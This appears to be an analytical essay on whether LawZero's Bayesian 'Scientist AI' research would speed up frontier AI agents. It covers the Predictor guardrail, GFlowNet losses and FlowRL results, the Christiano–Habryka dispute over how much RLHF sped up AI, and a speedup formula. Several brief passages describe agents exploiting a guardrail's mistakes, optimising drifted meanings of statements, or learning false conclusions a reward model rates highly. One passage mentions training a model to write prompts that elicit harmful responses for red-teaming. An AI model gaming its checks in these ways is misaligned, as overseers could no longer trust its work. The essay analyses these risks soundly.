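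An agent that learned from the guardrail's past decisions could find the guardrail's mistakes far more often than that. To address this, Bengio proposes training a single network to choose actions, estimate harm, and estimate how reliable its own answers are. Training would then keep the agent from optimizing its choices where the harm estimates are unreliable. He says the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety guarantee extends to this agent, but the paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves agents built on the Predictor to future work.

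The remedy would also help with capability, since an agent that discounts unreliable estimates of success should make fewer bad choices. But the agent must distinguish reliable estimates from unreliable ones, which current models often do poorly when they judge their own work.

### Bengio's case that the agent would be more capable

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called the Predictor a building block for safe agents. In the later interview, he said he expected Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power.

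His first reason is that the Predictor evaluates each statement in an argument, whereas a current model can earn a reward for a correct final answer even if its written reasoning contains a plausible but false step. The second is that causal knowledge still applies when the environment changes, as he has long argued.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither establishes an advantage over today's agents. Judging each statement helps only if the Predictor is good at telling true statements from false ones. GPT-6 Astra learned to write and test explicit models of unfamiliar games without any of these methods. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was also skeptical, arguing that companies would be investing more in the approach if it made AI more capable.

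LawZero has not published a trained version of the agent, so no one can say that it works at any scale. Bengio plans to start by training models of fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and comparing them with open models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero would also fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective.

Even these comparisons will be hard to interpret. Bengio said LawZero had found that the benchmark scores of most open models fall after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after the conversion to Scientist AI might therefore result mostly from the additional training itself rather than from the Scientist AI objective.

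A developer that wanted the complete agent would have to convert its training data, adopt the new objective, and train from scratch to keep the mathematical guarantees. Bengio expects this to take about as much computing as training a state-of-the-art model, which LawZero can't afford. Adding an equally capable Predictor to an existing agent would roughly double the computing needed for training. Either would be a large investment in an untested method, so this route is unlikely to speed up agents soon, even if its eventual effect is large.

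### Sampling answers in proportion to their reward

A developer could instead keep its agents as they are and change only the loss function in reinforcement learning. The most relevant candidate comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio's research group introduced in 2021. Most reinforcement learning trains a model to find the answer with the highest reward, whereas a GFlowNet learns to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. An answer with half the reward of another therefore appears half as often.

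The "flow" is probability. It starts at the first choice, splits at each later one, and reaches each finished answer in an amount equal to that answer's reward. For text, each choice is the next word.

This helps with Bayesian updating because a posterior is also a set of proportions. For the failed test, multiplying each prior by the chance of a pass gave 0.08 for a bug and 0.12 for an unreliable test. With those two numbers as rewards, a GFlowNet would learn to output "bug" 40% of the time and "unreliable test" 60% of the time, which matches the posterior. The posterior is easy to calculate directly when there are only two explanations, but a GFlowNet can also approximate it when there are too many to list.

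One way to train it is with the trajectory balance loss:

loss = (log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log R(x, y))²

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving that answer, and R(x, y) is the answer's reward. The system has to estimate Z(x), the total reward of all possible answers. The loss is zero for every answer only if π(y|x) equals R(x, y) / Z(x), the desired proportion.

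Suppose a model answers "bug" 70% of the time and already has the right total, Z = 0.20. For that answer, the expression inside the brackets is ln 0.20 + ln 0.70 − ln 0.08 = 0.56, for a loss of 0.31. Because the expression is positive, training makes the answer less likely. For "unreliable test", the expression is −0.69, for a loss of 0.48, so training makes that answer more likely. Both losses reach zero when the model answers "bug" 40% of the time and "unreliable test" 60% of the time.

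### The link to ordinary reinforcement learning

The method is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than it looks. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model that pursues reward alone may exploit flaws in how the reward is calculated. The model then maximizes:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, π_ref is the starting model, KL is a measure of how far the new model has drifted from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to:

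π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward r as the evidence. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) uses this expression as R in the trajectory balance loss, so its method has the same ideal result as penalized reinforcement learning.

As an example, suppose a model can answer a problem wrongly, correctly by a common method, or correctly by a rare one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The last two columns show the ideal result for two sizes of penalty:

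| Answer | Starting model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 70% | 24% | 2% |
| Right, common method | 25% | 63% | 82% |
| Right, rare method | 5% | 13% | 16% |

With a smaller penalty, the model gives more right answers but still uses the two methods in their original ratio of five to one. Without any penalty, a model that always used the common method would get just as much reward. Reinforcement learning often reduces the range of methods a model uses in this way, and the rare method might be the only one that works on a harder problem.

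However, these are the probabilities that the model will give an answer, not that the answer is true. The model does not acquire a weighted set of explanations of the world, and if the reward is wrong, the "posterior" is wrong too. This loss could make an agent try a wider range of solutions, but it would not directly supply the calibration or causal knowledge that agents lack according to the material claim. Rewards that penalize misplaced confidence address calibration more directly.

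### FlowRL's results

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts trajectory balance to language models that reason at length and compares it with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

| Model and test | Before | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
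| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 30.7% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 37.4% |

The mathematics scores are averages over six tests, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The paper's headline gain of ten percentage points over GRPO applies only to the 32-billion-parameter model. GRPO may have been a weak baseline for that model, since it lowered the model's score on one of the six tests from 27% to 19%. FlowRL's lead over the better of the two baselines was 3.2 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger one. On one test, AMC 2023, FlowRL scored lower than both baselines at both model sizes.

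Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of the models' solutions to competition problems, and it scored FlowRL's nearly twice as high as PPO's. On LiveCodeBench, however, FlowRL's lead over PPO shrank from 2.3 points on the average attempt to 1.8 points when any of 16 attempts could count. If variety were the main advantage, the lead should have grown with more attempts. This is only one set of problems, but it suggests that FlowRL mostly made the model better at problems that the PPO-trained model could also solve with enough tries.

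The original loss needed two changes before it worked on long answers. First, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over all its tokens (words or pieces of words), so an 8,000-token answer can cause huge, unstable updates. FlowRL divides this sum by the answer's length. Second, training reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model, so FlowRL weights each one to correct for how likely the current model is to produce it. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below PPO and GRPO.

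Dividing by length also changes what the model learns to do. If we set the new loss to zero, the model's probability for an answer becomes:

π_ref(y|x) × exp(|y| × (β r̂ − log Z))

Here |y| is the length of the answer and r̂ is its reward relative to other answers to the same question. In FlowRL, β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it. Length also multiplies the effect of the reward, so FlowRL no longer trains the model to sample answers in proportion to the original reward. Its results are good evidence that a loss derived from GFlowNets can be useful, but weaker evidence that an agent benefits from sampling a Bayesian posterior accurately.

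### Faster training from older answers

Bartoldson and colleagues, including Bengio, used trajectory balance mainly to save time. Many reinforcement learning methods can train only on answers the current model has just written, so the chips that update the model have to wait for the chips that generate answers. Trajectory balance can also train on answers from older versions of the model. In their system, most chips continuously generate answers and add them to a shared store, while another chip trains the model on samples from it.

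They first tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Training was nearly 50 times as fast as with VinePPO, the only other method to reach similar accuracy. Compared with a method already designed for speed, training was 1.5 times as fast and accuracy was 1.8% higher. When the task was summarizing forum posts, training was about five times as fast as with that kind of method.

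In another experiment, a model learned to write prompts that make a second model respond harmfully. Developers use such prompts to find weaknesses. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the new system cut training time from 37.4 hours to 5.7. But it used eight chips instead of one, so total computing rose from 37.4 chip-hours to 45.6. The old system also used the trajectory balance loss. In this case, the whole speed gain came from spreading the work over more chips, though the loss made that easier.

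The system still depends on recent answers. In one summarization experiment, it won 82% of comparisons when it looked for recent answers 50% of the time, but 67% when it did so 40% of the time. The loss also gives only one signal for each answer, which makes the updates noisy. To reduce the noise, Bartoldson and colleagues used about 20 answers per question, compared with about four in similar methods.

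That could be a serious obstacle for agents on long-horizon tasks. Making 20 complete attempts at a task that lasts several hours takes far more compute than writing 20 answers to a school mathematics problem. A single signal for each attempt also gives little information about which of its hundreds of steps was wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest scoring parts of an answer separately, which might help, but they leave this to future work.

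The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the FlowRL answers were at most 8,192 tokens long, while frontier agents work for far longer. FlowRL's lead over the best competing method was greater with the larger of the two models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Most of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested in pretraining did not become more valuable with scale, and FlowRL may not either.

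On the other hand, a developer could try this approach with very little work. FlowRL needs a new loss and a small network to estimate Z, while the system of Bartoldson and colleagues estimates Z from a batch of answers without an extra network. Both run on modified versions of open-source reinforcement learning software, and neither requires converting the training data or retraining the model from scratch. If the gains held for frontier agents, Bayesian research could affect them soonest through this route.

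But it's unclear how much of that effect counts toward the counterfactual speedup. GFlowNets are four years older than LawZero, and FlowRL came mostly from researchers at Chinese universities and research institutes. Both the original loss and FlowRL would probably be available even if LawZero had never existed. Only improvements that LawZero and like-minded groups make from now on would clearly count.

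### Teaching a model to imitate Bayesian updating

A third approach changes the training examples but keeps the same loss. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate Bayesian updating. The general idea is to invent problems small enough for a program to calculate the exact posterior, then train the model to give the program's answers.

Suppose an agent books flights for customers, half of whom care mainly about price and half mainly about speed. Customers choose according to their preference 80% of the time. When a customer picks the cheaper flight, the probability that they care mainly about price rises from 50% to 80%. A second cheap choice raises it to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the customer then picks a faster flight, it falls back to 80%. Training a model to imitate these answers gives it practice in updating its estimates by the right amount.

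A developer could instead train the model on what each customer really wanted. With enough examples, the model would learn the same probabilities, since 80% of the customers who pick one cheap flight care about price. But each customer would supply only a yes or a no, so the share of yeses among 100 customers would typically differ from 80% by about four percentage points. The Bayesian program supplies the 80% directly, so the model should need fewer examples.

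A developer could do this with little change, by mixing the new examples into its existing training. The main difficulty is that nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large software project or a scientific question. The method would therefore improve frontier agents only if what they learned on small problems carried over to large ones. For example, a model might learn to update well on evidence about customers and flights but still fail to update on evidence that its own code is wrong.

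The Predictor could in principle serve as the teacher where exact calculation is impossible. A developer would have it rank many possible actions, then train an agent to choose the ones it ranks highest. The agent would no longer need 2,000 calls to the Predictor for every task, but it would also learn the Predictor's mistakes.

### Doubts about the design

The usual objection to an AI that only predicts is that it can't experiment to find out which of several causal explanations is right. Wiblin raised a version of this with Bengio, asking whether such systems would always be at a disadvantage compared with agents that can try things out.

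Bengio answered that making the best prediction from existing data is a different problem from deciding which data to collect, and that an agent built on the Predictor could do the second. Existing data also contain causal information that weakens the objection. They include reports of many experiments, and facts such as the order of events rule out many explanations. Existing data help less with a company's private software, where nobody has run the relevant experiments. At present, the system would have to receive new results as part of a question or go through another round of training, while developers already train agents on the agents' own attempts.

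Wiblin also doubted that broad knowledge would be enough for practical work. He pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from recordings of any agent's actions and their results. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to plan.

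Such recordings would help, and developers presumably have many of them, but they are most informative about the situations that earlier agents reached. An agent that acts differently will reach situations that the recordings barely cover, and its estimates will be least reliable there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent visits those situations itself and learns from the outcome.

Another doubt is whether the system could tell facts from claims in subjects where few facts are certain. Bengio says it would learn the distinction mainly in mathematics and computing, then have to apply it to people and politics, where almost all the evidence consists of claims. If it can't apply the distinction there, he expects the Predictor to give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

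That kind of failure is fairly harmless in a guardrail, which can refuse to act, but it would cripple an agent. If all 20 possible actions have an estimated 50% chance of success, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

In his talk, Bengio himself warned of a subtler risk, that the statements the system uses in its explanations could drift from their ordinary meaning. "The repair worked" might come to mean something closer to "the engineers stopped complaining", because the two usually occur together. Bengio has arguments for why this shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the statements mean what they would to an ordinary language model. An agent would be especially exposed to this, because it would search for actions that make the statement likely, including actions that satisfy only the altered meaning.

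### Taking the parts without the safety rule

LawZero's strictest requirement, avoiding reinforcement learning, is also the easiest for a developer to drop. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil." He objects even to rewarding a system for accurately predicting the future, because the system could try to make the world more predictable or get people to give it more computing power.

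Bengio and colleagues apply this to tools as well. The Predictor may use a tool to improve its answer to the current question, but any part of the system that learns to choose tools must not learn from the effects of its choices on the world. This excludes the usual way of training an agent. (Scoring an answer against a fixed key is a less clear case, because it resembles fitting existing data.)

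The training rule against learning from consequences protects the safety guarantee, but the components can run without the rule. FlowRL already combines a loss from Bengio's earlier research with rewards for right answers. A developer could also train a Predictor as LawZero recommends, then fine-tune it as an agent with reinforcement learning. The agent would lose the guarantee but might keep much of the Predictor's knowledge. The third premise of the negligible claim, that little carries over because of this rule, therefore needs a better argument.

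The combination that could matter most is reinforcement learning with rewards from a good Predictor, though LawZero would presumably oppose it. It could extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a computer can't check. For example, an agent might write ten analyses of why a product is failing, and the Predictor would reward each according to the probability that its conclusion is true. If the Predictor were good at distinguishing true conclusions from false ones, the agent would improve at work that developers now find hard to train agents to do. Otherwise, the agent would learn to write false conclusions that the Predictor rates as probable.

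## Judging whether developers would get there anyway

Developers would probably find substitutes within months for the parts of Bayesian world-model research that fit easily into today's agents. Some big AI companies already work on similar methods. Only a full Predictor seems likely to take developers a year or more to replace, and using one at the frontier would cost billions of dollars. The closest precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers developed and which later made chatbots commercially successful. Estimates of how far it brought AI progress forward range from days to a couple of months.

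### Why adoption is not enough

If a developer adds one of LawZero's methods to its agent training and its agents improve, the improvement shows only that the method was useful and that LawZero got there first. The speedup is still limited to the extra time other groups would have taken to develop the method, which might be only a few weeks if they were about to publish the same idea.

A substitute for the Bayesian method can use different mathematics. An agent could learn to notice its errors from a Bayesian estimate of what is true, from a reward that penalizes misplaced confidence, or from extensive practice at checking its own work. A developer that gets the same ability in either of the last two ways has replaced the Bayesian method, even if nobody there ever derives it.

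Slow adoption reduces the speedup from publishing a method early. If LawZero published a method in 2027 and companies ignored it until one of them was about to find an equivalent, the speedup would be close to zero. The effect also depends on which companies adopt the method. A company a year behind the leaders could use it to catch up by six months without advancing the frontier.

### The dispute over human feedback

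In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. Paul Christiano, motivated by AI safety, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He wanted a simple version that worked, so that researchers could study how it failed and build something better. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical.

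Progress was slow at first. A mid-2017 prototype that applied the method to language models did not look good enough to scale up. A larger team started by Geoffrey Irving finished its first such project in 2019, and ChatGPT, which used the method, came out in November 2022. Some safety researchers then concluded that the work had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development.

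Christiano disagreed. He guessed that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in 2017–2020 and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The guess covers his part in early language model training as well as RLHF, and he called it a wild one. The two figures are at least consistent with each other. Four years is 1,461 days, so a speedup of 0.3% comes to:

0.003 × 1,461 = 4.4 days

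The head start would be about three days at 0.2% and about seven at 0.5%. The estimate assumes that a day of progress in 2017–2020 equals a day of progress later. If AI later improved twice as fast, the same head start would be worth only 2.2 days.

The calculation can't show whether 0.3% is right. Christiano's reasons for a low figure were that RLHF had mattered little to companies' revenue, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. He also argued more generally that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and that each person adds less when many people work on a problem at once.

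Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this badly underestimated the effect. He put ChatGPT's effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference from GPT-3. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. Between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT (a year and a half by his count, but actually nearly two and a half), no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI.

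When Christiano questioned the $10 billion figure, Habryka explained roughly how he got it. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, assumed it might vary by half depending on the year, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. That left $50–125 billion, of which ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20%. Christiano had not realized Habryka was counting investment so broadly. By that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

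They still disagreed about how much time the money had saved:

| Estimate | What it covers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher because he thought the new money went more directly into building powerful AI than most AI spending does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would have given RLHF much less credit.

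The commercial effect was therefore not the main disagreement, although it still accounts for a good part of the gap. Habryka thought they probably disagreed most about how important RLHF was. Christiano believed that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, conversational, and reached a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought RLHF was much better than imitation at stopping a chatbot from saying offensive things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

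Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so badly in early 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, and he took this as evidence that RLHF had no adequate substitute. But his argument assumed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, which was an outsider's guess. Another participant in the discussion objected that Microsoft had simply trained the model poorly. Other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing's did.

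They also disagreed about whether RLHF was inevitable. Christiano said John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him of the commercial consequences. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams with no link to Christiano. Google DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and announced two months before ChatGPT, looks like the work of such a team, but Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

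RLHF probably mattered more than Christiano thought, as Habryka argued, but Christiano was probably right that somebody would have used it before long. By 2022 the idea had been public for five years, and at least three companies had people who knew how to make it work. A few weeks seems a better guess than a few days for how much it sped up AI development.

### If it works, why aren't companies doing it?

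Bayesian world-model research resembles early RLHF because a small group is developing it for safety reasons while most of the industry pursues other approaches. But Christiano's team worked inside a frontier company, where colleagues could turn the team's results into a product, while LawZero has to persuade an outside company to use its results.

In the interview for 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave two answers to Wiblin's objection that companies would be investing more in Scientist AI if it made models more capable. He didn't think companies really understood the approach, and he conceded that this was partly his fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that companies had the money to try a different approach, but competition kept their attention on small improvements to the current one.

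Wiblin then suggested that a leading company would be foolish to move 20% of its staff to an unproven method, since it would fall behind if the method failed. A company already losing might find the gamble more attractive. Bengio found this plausible but was more interested in another possible adopter, a coalition of governments that could develop a safer kind of AI together.

Bengio's first answer has become weaker. LawZero published the mathematics on 2 July 2026, and no frontier developer appears to have announced a comparable system in the five months since. That isn't long, and a company might be testing the idea privately. But the theorem concerns safety rather than ability, so the lack of a theorem before July can't explain much of developers' earlier lack of interest.

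The second answer is better, and the history of RLHF supports it. Companies that had good reason to want a better chatbot took years to adopt a method that was already published. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano himself had once argued that RLHF couldn't be an important commercial bottleneck, because otherwise more people who cared about capabilities would be working on it. That argument, which is almost identical to Wiblin's objection, turned out to be unreliable.

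However, Bengio's defense makes it harder to argue that LawZero's research won't accelerate other developers. If companies are overlooking a method that would make their agents better, the replacement lag is long, and LawZero's success could speed up agents substantially. But if Wiblin is right, the method adds little and would cause hardly any speedup.

The research could also speed up frontier development by making agents easier to sell, even if it didn't make them more capable. Wiblin mentioned banks and the military as customers that hesitate to use agents they can't rely on, and Bengio agreed that early versions of Scientist AI would probably sell to such customers. A trusted guardrail could let companies sell them the agents they already have, and some of the revenue would go into building better ones. Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security products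 will reach US$21 billion by 2035, and a RAND report on how investment in trust could pay for itself by encouraging adoption. If so, LawZero might affect the frontier most through sales, as RLHF arguably did.

### What developers already work on

Companies have studied the problems that Bayesian methods are supposed to solve, despite competition. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in 2022 by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training models to predict whether they could answer a question. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of exam questions after pretraining, but that later training made its calibration worse.

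OpenAI returned to the subject in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025), which blames confident falsehoods partly on benchmarks that score a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same. The paper proposes giving the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then earns, on average:

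0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0

The model would get this score for declining to answer, so it should answer only when its confidence is higher than the score. Neither this rule nor the Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues tested needs a Bayesian world model.

Google has worked on subjects closer to LawZero's. Google DeepMind's Dreamer agents learn to predict the results of their actions and practice inside those predictions, and its Genie 3 system, released in August 2025, generates interactive scenes in which agents can train. Both are partial substitutes at best, because neither weighs competing explanations of the world. But Richens and Everitt, who proved that adaptable agents must learn causal models, work at Google DeepMind, and Qiu and colleagues' experiment on imitating Bayesian updating came largely from Google.

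Nothing comparable seems to exist for LawZero's conversion of ordinary text into attributed claims, or for a Predictor trained on the result. Counting only what LawZero and like-minded groups might add from now on, these are rough guesses at the replacement lag:

| Method | Comparable work elsewhere | Replacement lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for honest confidence | OpenAI, Anthropic, universities | Close to zero |
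| Training on exact Bayesian answers | Google | Close to zero |
| Better losses derived from GFlowNets | University groups, mostly in China | A few months |
| Predictor trained on converted text | None public | One to two years |

The last guess is the least certain. Companies publish only part of their research, so one of them may already have tried something similar. But if the approach works only when the new data format, the new objective and the Explainer are combined, a company improving its current recipe in small steps might take much longer than two years to find it.

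LawZero could also make its ideas easier to adopt. Bengio said LawZero planned to release its software for converting text, which selects verified facts by source rather than having people check each statement. A company could then try the new format without building its own converter.

### How fast rivals copy a success

Reasoning models are the best recent example of imitation. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Rivals followed quickly:

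| Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

DeepSeek also published DeepSeek-R1's weights and a description of its training. Other developers overtook OPINE-World within a month on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are much cheaper to work on.

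Imitation times like these are usually shorter than the replacement lag, because a rival that copies a success already knows that the approach works. That knowledge may help more than the technical details. Without it, the same company could spend years on other ideas, as most did while RLHF was available. But some of these companies had probably started on reasoning models before o1 appeared, and in those cases the replacement lag could be very short too.

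Fast imitation is also evidence against the stronger version of Bengio's point about attention. Fiercely competing companies found the staff and computing power for a major change in training once someone had shown that it worked. They seem to ignore unproven proposals rather than new methods in general. If LawZero demonstrated a clear gain in ability, companies would probably act soon enough to benefit from its head start.

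### LawZero's money and staff

Any such demonstration is probably still some way off. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. It began in June 2025 with nearly US$30 million from donors. *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025) put its team at more than 15 researchers. By July 2026 it had roughly 40 staff, and its executive director told Patriquin that he could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 later. In February 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) had reported an earlier plan for a team of more than 200.

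On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million to it. That is a little over US$200 million, or about six times the US$35 million that Bengio said LawZero had raised from philanthropy. The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

If LawZero spread its new money over three years, it would have around US$70 million a year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, so LawZero would have 1.4% of that amount. OpenAI's spending has surely grown since, and it has several rivals of similar size. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, compared LawZero's first $30 million with the roughly $200 billion that tech giants had spent on AI the year before. That comparison makes LawZero's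 funding look tiny, at 0.015% of the total, but most of the $200 billion was capital spending on data centers and equipment, much of which serves customers.

Even research budgets are an imperfect comparison, because companies spend most of them on other things. A company that put 1% of a $5 billion research budget into calibration and causal reasoning would spend $50 million a year, close to LawZero's whole budget. Outsiders don't know the real share. LawZero may well be one of the largest groups working on Bayesian world models, even though it is a very small part of AI research.

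Christiano's general argument that a small group with other aims adds little to total progress applies to LawZero, but he said that the details of a particular case could overturn it, and a small team mattered a good deal in the case of RLHF. LawZero's budget should cover the small-scale experiments it plans. Bengio said that a full-scale model would cost billions, and he hopes that a proof of concept will convince others to pay. LawZero can affect frontier agents in this way only if a much richer organization decides to act on its results.

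### A British program that changed course

ARIA, the British research funding agency, had a similar plan and gave up part of it. ARIA (2025) described Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that would combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to obtain guarantees about AI systems. An AI "gatekeeper" would use these models and proofs to identify and limit the risks of other agents. ARIA set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

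ARIA never made the main award. Its *Funded projects* lists that part of the program as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, attributes the decision to how fast frontier AI was improving. ARIA would broaden its mathematical tools and make them a component for the next generation of AI, instead of funding specialized AI systems to use them.

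ARIA, a funder with money, a detailed plan and several teams ready to start, decided that general models were improving too fast for a separate system to be worth building. This is evidence for a short replacement lag, at least for specialized systems. LawZero could be in the same position if frontier models become well calibrated before it has a competitive Predictor. But ARIA still believed in the overall vision, and the work it cancelled was not the same as LawZero's. ARIA's new plan may even affect frontier agents more than the cancelled work would have, since any developer could use a good set of tools.

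ARIA also took seriously the risk of speeding up others. In its call for a group to do the machine learning, it required a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights and even most concrete algorithmic ideas. It also expected the group to keep most patentable inventions as trade secrets. LawZero, by contrast, has published its theory and plans to release its data software. Secrecy would reduce any speedup, but it would also make it harder for LawZero to convince companies that its method works.

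### When AI does the research

The replacement lag is likely to change as AI takes over more of the work. If research at Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as before, as METR's estimate suggests, a method that would once have taken a company a year to find might take six months. But agents can also read papers, write code and test other people's ideas, so a company can try many proposals it would once have ignored.

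An invented example shows how these effects can pull in opposite directions. Suppose a company would need 12 months to find a certain method by itself, and has a 10% chance of noticing and testing an outside version promptly. On average, the outside research gives it the method 1.2 months earlier. The second row adds AI agents that halve the search time and raise the chance of a prompt test to 50%. In the third row, agents can find almost anything within a month:

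| Stage | Time to find it alone | Chance of testing the outside version | Average head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI help | 12 months | 10% | 1.2 months |
| AI speeds up search and testing | 6 months | 50% | 3 months |
| AI finds methods quickly | 1 month | 100% | 1 month |

So AI-run research could make outside ideas more influential for a while, even as it shortens the lag, and then make them nearly irrelevant.

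Current evidence fits the middle stage best. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than human experts when it chose experiments on set problems, but the models in *IdeaTaste* fell far behind human researchers at proposing concrete approaches. A company with such models can test a published idea efficiently but may still be slow to come up with such an idea itself. Even with better agents, validating a major advance would still take a great deal of computing, so the agents might test a small version of the Predictor within days while a full-scale trial waited months.

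LawZero could also shorten the lag through its own product. It expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and speed up research in fields from medicine to AI safety. A tool that chooses experiments well in those fields would probably also choose them well for AI agents. Developers could then improve their agents faster without adopting any of LawZero's training methods, and the replacement lag would depend on how soon their own models could do the same job. Those models already choose experiments well, at least on set problems.

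## Putting numbers on the speedup

A rough calculation puts the expected speedup between less than an hour and about 11 days, with a middle estimate of less than a day. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for seeing which guesses matter than for estimating the total. The expected speedup can be tiny even if a successful method would make agents arrive a month earlier.

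### The formula

expected days gained = p × a × s × L

Here p is the chance that the research yields a method that works in frontier agents, a is the chance that frontier developers adopt the method if it works, s is the fraction by which the method raises their rate of progress, and L is the replacement lag in days.

A faster rate leaves a lasting lead. In the earlier example of a 10% faster rate and a 100-day lag, developers with the method were ten days' worth of progress ahead when the others found an equivalent. From then on both groups move at the same speed, so nothing closes the gap. (The formula leaves out the correction for covering that distance at the faster rate, which is small when s is small.)

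By contrast, a one-off gain, such as the 10% improvement in training efficiency that put its users 14 days ahead, gives a temporary lead. Developers who find an equivalent later gain the same 14 days all at once and catch up.

Part of a one-off gain might last, because better agents also speed up research. If a year of progress doubles the speed of research, being 14 days ahead makes research about 2.7% faster. Over a lag of 180 days, that would add up to a lasting lead of nearly five days.

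According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, lifting a limit on training compute leads to unusually rapid progress only if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been without the limit. Catching up matters here too, because a lead from a Bayesian method lasts only if developers without the method can't quickly catch up.

If AI progress later speeds up for reasons other than better agents, such as a bigger supply of chips, the lead measured in days shrinks because developers make the same amount of progress in less time. But if better agents cause the speedup, it starts earlier for the developers who are ahead, so their lead in days remains.

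### Three illustrations

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Case | p | a | s | L | Expected gain | Gain if the method works and developers adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 180 | About 50 minutes | 1.8 days |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 270 | 0.8 days | 8 days |
| High | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 365 | 11 days | About 36 days |

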